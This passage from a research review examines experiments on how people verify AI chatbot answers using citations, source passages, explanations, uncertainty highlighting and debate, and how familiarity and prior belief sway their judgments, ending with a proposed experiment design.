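These results show the effect of good sources, since all the links were real and relevant and the pages were generally accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that junk or broken links would presumably not help, and could do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy.

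### Prompting people to check

People might check a chatbot's citations more often when it expresses doubt. In a pilot study by Sohn, Hong and Park, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, six adults answered quiz questions with a chatbot that began some answers with "I'm not sure". Each answer cited a page that either supported it or was unrelated. Participants checked the citation 70% of the time when the chatbot expressed doubt and 30% when it didn't.

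After checking the citations, participants adopted 57.8% of the answers with a matching citation and 16.1% of those with a mismatched one. People can evidently respond to a citation's quality once they see it, at least when the mismatch is obvious. But an answer with a mismatched citation can still be correct. Sohn and colleagues describe half of the chatbot's answers as correct across conditions, so participants who rejected answers with unrelated citations would have rejected many correct answers.

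Expressed doubt lowered adoption by 10 percentage points when the citation was mismatched and by 6.6 points when it matched. The researchers take this as a sign that it mainly discourages people from relying on badly supported answers. But each condition had 60 answers, so the two drops differ by just two answers.

The published averages are also hard to reconcile. Taken at face value, they imply that participants adopted nearly every unchecked answer with a mismatched citation but only about 62% of those with a matching one, even though they could not tell which citations matched without checking. With only six participants, chance can produce odd patterns like this, so the size of these effects is very uncertain. The increase in checking is large enough to be worth testing in a bigger study, preferably one with citations that look relevant but don't support the answer. Sohn and colleagues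 cite an estimate that about a quarter of ChatGPT's citations don't support its statements.

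## What changes when judges read the evidence itself

Few people open links, so experiments on citations mostly measure how people react to evidence they haven't read. Other researchers have put the source text on the screen, with or without an AI explanation beside it. People who see the source text catch more wrong answers than people who see only an explanation. The effect of seeing both is less clear.

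### Passages beside a wrong explanation

The main experiment on this question, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), asked 80 people to decide whether claims were true or false. It used GPT-3.5, which newer systems have long overtaken. The claims were hard because their writers had composed them from Wikipedia articles to fool other people, and checking each one took at least two sentences from Wikipedia. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Each participant judged 20 claims, half of them true, and the instructions discouraged searching the web.

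The researchers put 16 people in each of five groups. The first group saw only the claim. The second also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs chosen by a search program. The third saw the claim with the model's verdict and a short explanation. The fourth saw both the paragraphs and an explanation that cited them. The fifth saw a two-sided explanation.

The model had the same ten paragraphs when it generated each explanation. It judged 78% of the claims correctly with the paragraphs and 59.5% without them. In the table, "right" and "wrong" describe the ordinary one-sided explanation for a claim, even for groups that never saw that explanation.

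| What participants saw | Accuracy when the explanation was right | Accuracy when the explanation was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% | – |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Source passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% | – |

Across all the claims, people were about equally accurate with the explanation (74%) and with the passages (73%), and the explanation saved them a minute and a half per claim. But when the model was wrong, people who saw only the explanation accepted 65% of its verdicts and did worse than chance.

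Adding the passages to a wrong explanation reduced acceptance of wrong verdicts from 65% to 57%, but people still did worse than those who had the passages without an explanation.

The numbers suggest that the explanation mainly made people readier to agree with the AI. Compared with passages alone, the combined display raised agreement with the model's right verdicts by 8 points and with its wrong verdicts by 11. In terms of signal detection, d′ was about 0.91 with passages and 0.95 with both, while c fell from about −0.35 to −0.65. (The group with passages alone never saw the model's verdicts, so for them agreement only means reaching the same conclusion.)

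Si and colleagues conclude that combining the two has no complementary benefit, but whether it helps depends on how often the model is right. At the accuracy rates in the table, judges would be more accurate with the combined display than with passages alone if the model were right more than about 58% of the time. With this model, the combined display would have raised judges' overall accuracy from about 73% to 77%.

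*CANDY* (2025), a study of fact-checking in Chinese, also found that people were more accurate with a language model and web search than with the model alone, by 0.7 to 6.3 percentage points across all eight comparisons. These figures average over cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong, so they could hide the kind of harm that the 2023 experiment found.

### How firm the 2023 results are

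With 16 people in a group, only large differences are detectable. The model was wrong about roughly four of each participant's 20 claims, so each person's score on those claims was very imprecise. The standard deviations ranged from 16 to 26 percentage points, about what chance alone would produce over four difficult questions.

The improvement from 35% to 43% when passages were added to a wrong explanation was not statistically significant (p = 0.15), although the researchers write in the introduction that showing both significantly reduced overreliance. They report no test of the 11-point gap between showing passages alone and showing both. Based on the published standard deviations, the gap's 95% margin of error is about 16 points, so it could be due to chance.

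The advantage of passages over an explanation is a little more certain, at 19 points with a margin of about 17. The paper also reports that a wrong explanation was significantly worse than no help, but that difference is 14 points with a margin of about 17, so it is less certain than the paper suggests. The published p-values match one-sided tests, which check for a difference only in the expected direction and so reach significance more easily.

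Compared with the one-sided explanation, the two-sided explanation raised accuracy from 35% to 56% when the one-sided explanation was wrong (p = 0.009) and lowered it from 87% to 73% when the one-sided explanation was right (p = 0.008). Palod and colleagues also found that people accepted wrong exam answers less often when they saw two-sided explanations without any sources.

People who saw both sides often had to choose between two plausible arguments. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins. The supporting argument put him third and the opposing one put him fifth, and some participants believed the wrong one. In about 27% of their comments, participants said that both sides had reached the same answer, which happened because the model sometimes failed to argue its assigned side. This was a useful clue, but a newer model would probably argue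 for the wrong side more competently.

### Why the passages did not help more

The search program found every sentence needed to check a claim in 81.5% of cases, and the model was wrong more often when any were missing. The published figures imply that some evidence was missing for about 27% of the claims with a wrong explanation, compared with 16% of those with a right one. Still, all the evidence needed to correct the model was available in nearly three quarters of the cases where it was wrong.

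Participants can't have read all ten paragraphs, which totaled nearly 1,900 words, because they spent only 2.7 minutes on each claim, including the explanation. The page showed only the first paragraph in full until they clicked on the others. It also highlighted words from the claim, which would have encouraged people to look for matching words. People who saw the paragraphs with no explanation to mislead them still got only 54% of these claims right.

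Si and colleagues report that people shown both the explanation and the passages took slightly longer than people shown only the passages, and conclude that they read both. But someone could spend the same time reading the explanation first and then looking through the passages for support, and total time can't distinguish that from checking the passages independently.

The participants' comments suggest how they caught errors. When people who had only the explanation correctly overruled it, 40.7% of the reasons they gave were contradictions within it. For instance, one explanation called a claim about the death and burial of Charles Evans Hughes false, then gave details that showed it was true. For people who also had the passages, 63.5% of the reasons came from the passages and only 15.9% from contradictions. Readers can therefore use evidence to overrule a model, but they need it more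 when the explanation is consistent.

Participants who saw passages, with or without an explanation, were also more confident than those who saw only explanations, even when their judgements were wrong. When participants who saw both passages and an explanation rejected a correct explanation, they had most often misread the evidence (38.1%) or found too little of it (28.6%).

### Two documents inside the task

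A larger and more recent experiment had more hopeful results. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people assess an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. The system was Qwen2.5-14B, a medium-sized model that researchers can run on their own computers. For each claim, people saw the system's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two boxes they could open to see the documents it had used. Half of the verdicts were wrong by design.

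The researchers compared three types of explanation. A verdict explanation quoted or summarised the parts of the documents that supported the verdict. An uncertainty explanation described where the claim and documents agreed or conflicted, and how this affected the model's certainty. The control explanation only repeated the verdict and the percentage.

Most people looked at the evidence. Without a real explanation, 83% of participants opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% with an uncertainty explanation and 57% with a verdict explanation. Only three people in the study never opened a document. People opened the documents far more often than they open links to outside pages, probably because opening a box took one click and didn't take them away from the task.

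Because Warren and colleagues assigned explanation types at random, their results are good evidence that explanations made people open the documents less often. Opening them less often did no visible harm. People used 73% of the system's correct verdicts and 36% of its incorrect ones, and explanation type had no reliable effect on how often they used its advice (p = 0.164).

| Explanation type | Correct verdicts used (H) | Incorrect verdicts used (F) | d′ | c |
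|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 | −0.12 |
| Verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 | −0.22 |
| Uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 | −0.05 |

Verdict explanations increased the use of correct and incorrect verdicts by similar small amounts, as explanations have done in other studies, but these differences could be due to chance. The explanations also contained quotations from the documents, so participants could read some of the evidence without opening any boxes, and those who opened fewer may have missed little of it.

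The researchers removed the names of the sources and told participants to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable. Many still tried to judge it by its format, its language and above all its statistics. One wrote that they usually sided with the AI if the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although nothing on the screen showed whether a source was respectable. This finding comes from written comments rather than a test that added or removed numbers, but it suggests that people can read the evidence and still accept it for superficial reasons.

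The main limit of the experiment is that everyone could open the documents, so it can't show what effect the evidence had. People may have resisted wrong verdicts because they read the documents, or because the task made them cautious. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis that includes this experiment, acknowledges that easy access to evidence may have made up for weaknesses in the explanations and so hidden differences between them.

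The experiment's figures on trust are also hard to reconcile. The paper reports a positive correlation between trust and use of the system's advice overall, but negative correlations within all three groups. Both could be correct only if the groups differed greatly in trust and in use of the advice. They didn't, so either the overall correlation or the group correlations are probably wrong.

### Why the two experiments look so different

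In a 2023 experiment, people given passages and an explanation accepted 57% of the wrong verdicts, while in a 2026 experiment, people who could consult documents used only 36% of them. The experiments also differed in nearly every other way.

| | 2023 experiment | 2026 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Written to fool readers | From professional fact-checking sites |
| Evidence | Ten paragraphs, one open | Two documents, both closed |
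| Possible responses | True or false | Use the AI prediction or do more research |
| Time | 2.7 minutes per claim on average | Limit of five minutes per claim |
| Model | GPT-3.5 | Qwen2.5-14B |
| AI verdicts that were right | 78% | 50% |

The response options probably matter most. Someone who couldn't decide in 2023 had to guess, and the model's verdict was a natural guess. In 2026 an undecided person could choose to do more research, which took no effort because no research followed. When the model's verdict was wrong, that choice counted as declining it, even if the person had no idea it was wrong.

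If this option made people more cautious, they should also have accepted fewer right verdicts, and they did, accepting 73% in the 2026 experiment compared with 87% in the 2023 one. People in the 2026 experiment were more reluctant to follow the AI, with an acceptance threshold of about −0.13 compared with −0.65. But they were hardly better at telling when it was right, with a d′ of about 0.99 compared with 0.95. The two experiments used different claims and models, so the close match in d′ may be partly a coincidence.

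Warren and colleagues first planned to ask participants whether each claim was true. In a trial with five people, participants often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added the time limit to direct attention back to the AI. If they had kept the original question, they might have found less use of the AI's advice, or more guessing.

Checking the explanations also took less effort in the 2026 study, because participants had two documents to search instead of ten paragraphs and the explanations pointed to specific parts of numbered documents. Warren and colleagues suggest that this made misreadings easier to spot. Some participants said they noticed errors in the AI's logic by comparing its explanation with the evidence. But the 2023 explanations also quoted and cited passages, and participants often said the quotations made the explanations convincing,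 even when the model had misused the quoted text.

Neither model represents the systems people use now. A more capable model would make fewer mistakes on claims like these, but its remaining mistakes might be harder to spot. The results are better evidence of how people handle explanations and documents than of how often a current chatbot would mislead them.

### Articles, excerpts or an explanation

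In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (March 2026), Irons, Cooper and colleagues randomly varied what people could check an answer against. They asked 162 Americans to check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. Some details were simple, such as where a study took place, while others summarised the main finding or listed recommendations. About 30% were plausible but wrong answers that the researchers had asked the model to produce.

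One group of 54 could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that shared the most words with the answer. The third saw only an AI explanation, which the researchers presented as a different AI's check of the answer. All three groups judged whether the answer matched the article, so the full article should have settled every question, unlike the Wikipedia passages in the 2023 experiment, which often didn't settle the question.

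The paper gives overall accuracy and acceptance. Since 30% of answers were wrong, the share of right answers accepted follows from

H = (accuracy + acceptance − 30) / 1.4

with everything in percent. The share of wrong answers accepted, F, is then (acceptance − 0.7H) / 0.3. The values of H, F, d′ and c below are estimates because the 30% is an average.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
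|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| All answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (H) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (F) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| d′ | 1.97 | 1.87 | 1.83 |
| c | −0.35 | −0.07 | −1.16 |
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |

People with the explanation missed more than half of the wrong answers, while people with source text missed about a quarter or fewer. The paper's own test of accuracy on wrong answers confirms that the explanation group did worse than both source-text groups. The explanation group made up for this by accepting nearly every right answer, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly across the three kinds of support (p = 0.08). If half of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, accuracy would have been about 82% with either kind of source text and 69%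 with the explanation.

Most of the difference again seems to come from the threshold. The d′ for the explanation is uncertain because small changes in an acceptance rate near 100% change it a lot. The d′ also partly reflects the model's judgement rather than the reader's. When the researchers asked the model to justify a wrong answer, it sometimes explained why the answer was wrong, and they kept those explanations. Participants who followed such an explanation rejected the answer without finding the error themselves. Participants would probably have over-relied on the model even more if its explanations had always defended the answer.

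The short passages worked nearly as well as the full article and took less time, but they may be less suitable for complicated answers. On simple details, accuracy didn't differ reliably between the groups. On lists and summaries, people did better with the article than with the explanation. They also did somewhat better with the article than with passages, though that difference could be due to chance. People with passages were also the most likely to reject a right answer. A few paragraphs often can't confirm every item in a list, and Irons and colleagues suspect that people then preferred to reject the answer.

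They compare this with earlier research on automation, which found that tools that gather information tend to help people, whereas tools that recommend a decision can make them worse at noticing mistakes. The passages provided information only, while the explanation also included a decision. Participants did not rate the explanation as more trustworthy than the article or the passages, but they did place more trust in the AI that had produced the answers (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 and 4.3).

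The researchers replaced participants who repeatedly failed to open the material. The results therefore show how evidence affects people who open it, but they overstate the effect it would have if a product simply offered it. No group went without support, and none saw passages and an explanation together, so the experiment can't show whether an explanation weakens the benefit of the passages.

### Directing readers to the doubtful parts

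Checking everything takes time, so readers would benefit from knowing where an error is likely. Si and colleagues suggest showing people an explanation when the model is probably right and source passages when it is probably wrong. A simpler approach is to mark the uncertain parts of an answer.

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, tested this with 120 people, who used a search tool based on GPT-3 to decide which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. Language models generate text in small pieces and assign a probability to each. For some participants, the tool coloured a measurement red when the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. For others, it also coloured the remaining measurements green.

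In the last task, the tool's first answer often contained a mistake. Without highlighting, 26% of people chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw red marks and 58% of those who saw red and green. Highlighting did not reliably change how people rated the tool's reliability.

The improvement came mostly from people asking follow-up questions. Among those who began the last task by asking the tool for the whole comparison at once, 15 of the 31 who saw highlighting asked a useful follow-up question, compared with 2 of the 19 who saw none. On the preceding task, where the first answers were mostly reliable, 5 of 24 people with highlighting did so. The highlighting therefore prompted people to check mainly when there was a problem to find, although about half still didn't check.

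Checking was unusually productive in this experiment because the researchers had given the model the true measurements for every question except the first one in the last task. A second question therefore usually produced the right figures, whereas an ordinary chatbot might repeat its mistake. The tool also had no sources, and participants who saw highlighting were more likely to complain about that. They knew which number to doubt but could only check it by asking the same system.

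An earlier experiment in the same paper shows how much it can help to be able to look things up. It gave 90 people either a search tool based on GPT-3.5 or an ordinary web search. On easy car comparisons, both groups were right more than 90% of the time, and people with the AI tool took about half as long. On a comparison that the model tended to get wrong, 93% of people with web search chose correctly, against 47% of those with the AI tool. Of the 51 people using the AI tool, 27 received a wrong answer and chose the wrong car, and none of those 27 questioned the figures and asked again.

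Highlighting can only help if the model assigns lower certainty to its wrong statements than to its right ones. In the 2026 fact-checking experiment, Warren and colleagues arranged the claims so that the system's stated certainty was unrelated to whether its verdict was correct. People still used more of the high-certainty verdicts (63%) than of the low-certainty ones (47%). A chatbot that marked its true statements as doubtful and its false ones as certain could therefore lead readers to check the wrong statements.

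## Whether familiarity still counts once the evidence is shown

It is unclear whether people who can see the evidence still favour explanations that sound familiar. Source passages help people catch wrong answers, but none of the experiments with passages deliberately compared familiar explanations with unfamiliar ones. Most research on repetition makes statements familiar without showing participants evidence.

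The effect of familiarity is the share of familiar explanations that judges accept minus the share of unfamiliar ones they accept. Comparing this gap between judges who see only the explanation and judges who also see the evidence shows whether familiarity still counts once the evidence is shown. If the gap is 12 percentage points without evidence, for example, it might disappear with evidence, shrink to 5 points or stay at 12. It could also grow if people search the evidence for words that support the explanation they recognise.

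### When a lasting gap is reasonable

If the gap stayed at 12 points, it would look as though judges had ignored the evidence. But people who weigh evidence perfectly can still disagree afterwards if they started with different beliefs. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before the judge sees the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

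Suppose the man who takes pravastatin has found over the years that four out of five warnings about food and medicines were right. Before checking, he puts the odds that grapefruit juice is a problem at 4 to 1, or 80%. He then reads the drug's leaflet, which names several things to avoid but not grapefruit. If a leaflet like this is six times as likely to omit grapefruit when the juice is harmless as when it isn't, the odds become 4 to 6, and his belief should fall to 40%. Someone who had never heard such warnings and started at even odds would end at 1 to 6, or about 14%. Neither person made a mistake, but they were 30 percentage points apart before reading the leaflet and still 26 points apart afterwards.

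Suppose the chatbot's explanation is so easy to read that it feels truer than his experience justifies, and that this doubles the odds. They become 8 to 6 instead of 4 to 6. His belief is then 57%, so he wrongly sides with the chatbot against the leaflet, even though he gave the evidence its full weight.

Doubling the odds without justification pushes a belief past 50%, and so changes the verdict, only if the correct belief is between 33% and 50%. If the leaflet had favoured the harmless view by 20 to 1, his belief would have been 17% without the extra factor of 2 and 29% with it, and he would have kept the juice either way.

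Repetition could plausibly double the odds a person gives to a claim being true. A common formula converts the average effect that Ye and colleagues found, 0.37 standard deviations, to an odds ratio of about 2. That ratio describes how often ratings fall above a given point on the scale, which is only a proxy for degree of belief. The effect can also be much smaller. In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, 199 moderators rated 48.5% of repeated COVID-19 headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of new ones. That is an odds ratio of about 1.14, which would change a verdict only if the correct degree of belief were between about 47% and 50%.

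People have some reason to trust familiar claims. Wänke and Hansen (2015), in *Relative Processing Fluency*, note that relying on ease of processing may be rational, because that ease carries information about the world. If someone has already met 60% of the true claims in some field and 30% of the false ones, recognising a claim should double the odds that it is true. Familiarity should not count as evidence if the person recognises the claim only because the same chatbot made it yesterday.

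Scholl, Greifeneder and Bless (2014) found in *When Fluency Signals Truth* that how easily people could process a statement influenced their truth judgements more after ease had led them to correct answers than after it had misled them. Someone who mostly gets correct answers from a chatbot may therefore learn to trust answers that read easily, including the wrong ones.

### Repetition combined with advice

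The psychology experiments closest to this question gave people advice about whether a statement was true, rather than evidence. In *Experiential fluency and declarative advice jointly inform judgments of truth*, Unkelbach and Greifeneder (2018) ran four experiments that varied ease of processing and advice independently. The researchers described the advice as highly valid. Ease still influenced how true people thought the statements were, and forgetting the advice can't explain this because it stayed available throughout.

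Unkelbach and Greifeneder found that ease of processing and advice had additive effects on people's judgments of truth. Advice that a statement is false lowers its rating by about the same amount whether the statement is easy or hard to process, so the gap between easy and hard statements remains. If evidence works like advice, showing it would move people's judgments towards the truth without removing the effect of familiarity.

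The way researchers measure belief can affect whether the gap between familiar and unfamiliar claims shrinks once evidence is shown. Suppose familiarity doubles the odds people give a claim. If the odds start even, belief rises from 50% to 67%. If evidence has already raised the odds to 20 to 1, belief rises from 95% to 98%. Familiarity has the same effect on the odds in both cases, but the gap falls from 17 points to 2 because belief can't go above 100%. A smaller gap in percentages therefore doesn't prove that evidence weakened the effect of familiarity. Comparing odds, or the z-scores of signal detection theory, avoids most of this problem.

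Other results suggest that the effect of repetition is hard to remove. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) list experiments in which repetition still affected people's judgements when they had contrary knowledge, received advice from reliable sources or were paid for accuracy. They also say that people tend to underestimate how much repetition affects their own judgements, which would make the effect difficult to correct for. Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues studied repetition together with source credibility in four experiments, reported in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*. Both had a robust effect on how accurate people thought the statements were, according to *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news*, a 2023 survey of the psychology of misinformation.

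### Warning labels and corrections

Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018), in *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, tested repetition with headlines from invented news stories that had circulated around the 2016 American election, shown as they had appeared on Facebook. Seeing a headline once made people rate it as more accurate later in the same session and a week afterwards, even when it carried a label saying that fact-checkers contested the story. People still found the stories hard to believe overall.

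The wording of a label may matter. Ye and colleagues describe a study in which labeling false information "disputed" did little to change the effect of repetition, while more explicit labels such as "false" eliminated it. "Disputed" only means that someone disagrees, which is true of many correct claims.

Ye and colleagues also compared several kinds of sign that a statement was false, all given during the first exposure. The table shows how much each changed the effect of repetition compared with no sign at all. (The paper calls these figures effect sizes, but they fit its other results only if they are changes.)

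| Sign that the statement was false | Change in the effect of repetition | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| Label | +0.04 | 5 |
| Doubtful wording, such as "it is unlikely that" | −0.57 | 7 |
| Unreliable source | −0.73 | 16 |
| Correction straight after reading | −0.91 | 2 |
| Correction at the end of the exposure phase | −1.12 | 7 |

Without any sign, the effect of repetition was 0.43, so a drop of 1.12 would mean that people rated corrected statements as much less true than new ones. The comparison isn't a clean test of whether a correction can override familiarity, because only the repeated statements had been corrected. Familiarity may still have made those statements seem truer, even as people rated them lower because they remembered that they were false. Separating the two effects would require new statements that carried the same correction.

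Most of these categories are also very small, and Ye and colleagues urge caution about them. The result for labels comes from five effect sizes, with a margin of error of about 0.34 either way, so labels might do nothing or might remove most of the effect.

General warnings that some statements will be false seem to help less. The effect of repetition was 0.34 in studies that gave such a warning before the first reading and 0.44 in studies that didn't, but the difference wasn't reliable once the researchers adjusted for other features of the studies. A warning just before the final ratings made almost no difference (0.38 versus 0.37). Jiang and colleagues read the earlier literature slightly differently and conclude that warnings weaken the effect but don't eliminate it. A general warning gives people a reason to doubt new and repeated statements alike, so it probably wouldn't narrow the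 gap between them much.

### Why evidence might do more

Advice and labels are weaker than evidence because the reader can't examine the reasons behind them. Their force depends entirely on how much the reader trusts whoever gave them, so a person who distrusts fact-checkers has no reason to be swayed by their labels. A passage from the drug's leaflet also depends on trust, but the reader can compare it with the explanation. The man can see that the leaflet for simvastatin mentions grapefruit and the one for pravastatin doesn't.

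A label also doesn't replace the wrong explanation. Someone who learns only that the grapefruit warning is "disputed" still has a coherent story about an enzyme and no other account of what happens to the drug. Referential theory holds that truth judgements depend on how coherently ideas are linked in memory. If so, a passage that describes how the body clears pravastatin should weaken belief in the warning more than a label does, because it supplies competing links.

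The effects of a label may fade while the claim still feels familiar. *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news* describes research by Swire and others in which familiarity contributed to the continued influence effect, in which people keep believing false information after learning it has been corrected. This should be less of a problem when someone judges a chatbot's answer with the source in view, but the problem could return a week later, when they remember the answer but not the source.

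People have to interpret evidence, and some participants in Si and colleagues' experiment misread their passages. Someone who can't follow a page of pharmacology could get more help from an adviser who is nearly always right and just says "this is false." So the results on advice don't show that evidence would work at least as well, but they do make it risky to assume that familiarity stops mattering once a judge has better information.

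### Familiar claims in a fact-checking experiment

Warren and colleagues came closer to answering the question, because their participants could open the documents behind an AI's verdict. After the main task, participants reported how much they had known about each claim before the experiment, and 58% of the time they reported knowing nothing. The researchers combined the remaining responses into one group and compared how often people used the AI's verdict with and without prior knowledge of the claim.

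| Type of explanation | Verdicts used, some prior knowledge | Verdicts used, no prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 55.7% |
| Verdict | 55.3% | 59.2% |
| Uncertainty | 50.8% | 52.6% |

None of the differences was reliable. When the groups are pooled, agreement was 53% with prior knowledge and 56% without. This 3-point difference has a margin of error of about 5 points if the responses were independent. At face value, this rules out a large increase in agreement for familiar claims.

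However, the comparison could have missed an effect of familiarity. If a claim feels truer because people have heard it before, they should agree with the AI more when it calls the claim true and less when it calls the claim false. For example, the AI correctly rejected the claim that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating the energy it took to build. Someone who found that claim familiar and therefore believable would have been less likely to use the verdict. Because the researchers balanced true and false verdicts, the two effects would have largely cancelled out in the average.

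The measure of prior knowledge combined familiarity with the claim and knowledge of its topic. About 60% of responses in the prior-knowledge group came from people who had come across something similar but not the claim itself. People said they had been confident they knew whether the claim was true in only 2.5% of all responses.

Warren and colleagues tried to keep familiarity out of the experiment, which was reasonable for their purposes but limits what the null result can show. After trial sessions, they replaced claims that were too vague, too hard to understand or too familiar, and they told participants to approach every claim as new. The claims most likely to sway participants through familiarity may therefore have been missing, and participants who followed the instructions would have tried to resist the influence of any familiarity that remained.

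Participants rated their prior knowledge only after reading the claims, the explanations and perhaps the evidence, so they may have picked up some of that knowledge during the experiment. The same applies to the studies that PsyPost described.

Two other results suggest that prior knowledge did affect people in some ways. They relied more on what they already knew when they knew something about a claim. And they rated explanations of the verdict as more useful than no real explanation only when they knew nothing about the claim (5.24 against 4.60 on a seven-point scale). But everyone could open the documents, so we can't tell from this study whether prior knowledge would have affected people more without that evidence.

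### Judges who already have an opinion

Prior belief is easier to study than familiarity, because researchers can ask people for their view before showing them anything. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 Americans based on their views on COVID-19, half who broadly accepted the scientific consensus and half who were sceptical of it. Participants judged claims that experts had determined to be true or false from journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks.

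In some sessions, one AI consultant argued for an assigned side, which was right about half the time. In others, two AIs debated opposite sides. All the AIs were copies of GPT-4o, and the researchers gave them relevant sources to cite. Judges answered and rated their confidence, took part in three rounds of argument in which they could ask questions, and then answered again.

The sessions with one consultant show how much it mattered whether an argument agreed with the judge's first answer. The table gives the share of sessions in which judges ended up agreeing with the consultant. The last two rows are derived from the first two.

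| | Consultant supported the judge's first answer | Consultant opposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant was right (H) | 89.6% | 74.7% |
| Consultant was wrong (F) | 81.1% | 50.7% |
| d′ | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| c | −1.07 | −0.34 |

Judges were much more likely to accept an argument for the answer they already held. Agreement with their first answer raised acceptance by 15 points when the consultant was right and by 30 points when it was wrong. Judges also seem to have been better at telling right arguments from wrong ones when the consultant opposed their first answer, although the difference in d′ could be due to chance. Still, a wrong consultant persuaded judges to abandon a correct first answer in about half of the sessions where it tried.

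The debates let judges read the case for both sides. Based on the published figures, judges who began with the right answer kept it in 85% of debates, compared with 69% of sessions with one consultant. Judges who began with the wrong answer corrected it in 45% of debates and 46% of consultant sessions. So the advantage of debate came from helping judges keep right answers, since on average they were no more likely to correct wrong ones than with a single consultant.

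Judges whose first answer was wrong still held it after the debate 55% of the time. This doesn't prove that they gave their first answer too much weight, because claims that people get wrong at first may be harder, and the debater on the wrong side also had sources. A judge who started with good reasons for a false belief and then heard strong arguments on both sides could reasonably keep it.

Confidence gives some help in deciding whether the judges were stubborn. In debates, they corrected 61.5% of the wrong answers they had held with low confidence, 50% of those with moderate confidence and 33.3% of those with strong confidence. Bayes' rule predicts this pattern, provided the confidence was justified. Working back from the published rates, first answers were right about 70% of the time when judges were strongly confident and about 56% of the time otherwise. Some of their confidence was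 therefore earned. But "strongly confident" covered ratings from 70 to 100 out of 100, so many of these judges were surer than they should have been. (The low-confidence rate appears to rest on only 13 sessions.)

Judges' general beliefs about COVID-19 mattered less than the recruitment would suggest. Before the debates, judges with mainstream views were right 64.2% of the time and sceptics 62.0%. Afterwards, mainstream judges were right 71.1% of the time and sceptics 69.0%. The claims were specific enough that a judge's general views rarely settled the answer. For example, a firm believer in masks could easily misjudge the claim about cloth masks. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about first answers to particular questions than about deeply held convictions.

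Rahman and colleagues provided sources in every session and never varied how familiar the arguments were. Jiang and colleagues varied familiarity for people with strong opinions but showed them no evidence. In the main model of their second experiment, repetition raised ratings of claims on participants' own side by 0.11 points more than ratings of claims against their views, with a margin of about 0.41 either way. The effects of repetition and prior belief may therefore add up, as those of ease and advice did for Unkelbach and Greifeneder, but the margin is wide enough to allow a sizeable interaction.

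### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied both how familiar an AI explanation is and whether judges see the evidence. One may exist but be easy to miss, because psychologists write about repetition and fluency while computer scientists write about explanations and reliance. The obvious design would show judges familiar or unfamiliar explanations, with or without the evidence.

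The materials would be pairs of true and false explanations that match in length, style and vocabulary. In the enzyme explanation, for example, only the name of the drug would have to change. Each participant would judge one explanation from each pair, and half of the explanations they saw would be true. Researchers could then tell whether familiarity makes people more willing to accept explanations, whether true or false, worse at telling true ones from false ones, or both.

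Researchers could create familiarity by having participants read a random half of the explanations beforehand for another purpose, such as sorting them by topic. They would then tell participants that half of all the explanations were wrong. Because the selection was random, having read an explanation would be no evidence that it was true. A judge who followed Bayes' rule would accept familiar and unfamiliar explanations equally often, so any gap would be unjustified.

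One group of participants would see a short passage beside each explanation that settles the question. A second group would see an equally long passage on the same topic that leaves the question open. Even an uninformative passage might reassure people, as a link does when they don't open it, so a third group would see no passage to test for this effect. Each participant should see explanations that vary in familiarity, because Wänke and Hansen argue that a change in how easily people process information may affect their judgements more than the level of ease does.

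A model for the results would be

z(P) = β₀ + β₁T + β₂E + β₃TE + β₄R + β₅RE

where P is the chance that a judge accepts an explanation and z is the same function as in signal detection theory. T is 1 if the explanation is true, E is 1 if the judge sees the settling passage, R is 1 if the judge has read the explanation before, and each is 0 otherwise. The pull of familiarity is β₄ without the evidence and β₄ + β₅ with it, so β₅ is the interaction to estimate. (A fuller model would also let familiarity affect true and false explanations differently.)

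If β₅ cancelled β₄, showing source passages would be enough to remove the effect of familiarity. A smaller negative β₅ would mean that evidence reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. If β₅ were close to zero, the effects of evidence and familiarity would be additive. Passages would still prevent many errors, but familiar wording would decide the close cases. A positive β₅ would be the worst result, since it would suggest that people use the passage to confirm what they recognise.

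These readings hold only if participants used the passages. β₃ tests this by measuring how much better people tell true explanations from false ones when they see the passage. If β₃ were near zero, an unchanged gap would show only that people hadn't read the evidence or couldn't follow it.

Even with random assignment, the design tests only the familiarity that comes from reading a text last week. People also find explanations familiar because they have heard similar ones for years and believe them. To study that kind of familiarity, researchers could teach participants facts about an invented world, as Lombrozo did with her alien diseases. They could set the prior odds at 4 to 1 for one explanation, supply evidence that favours its rival by 6 to 1, and see whether people's confidence in the first explanation ends up nearer to 40% or to 57%.

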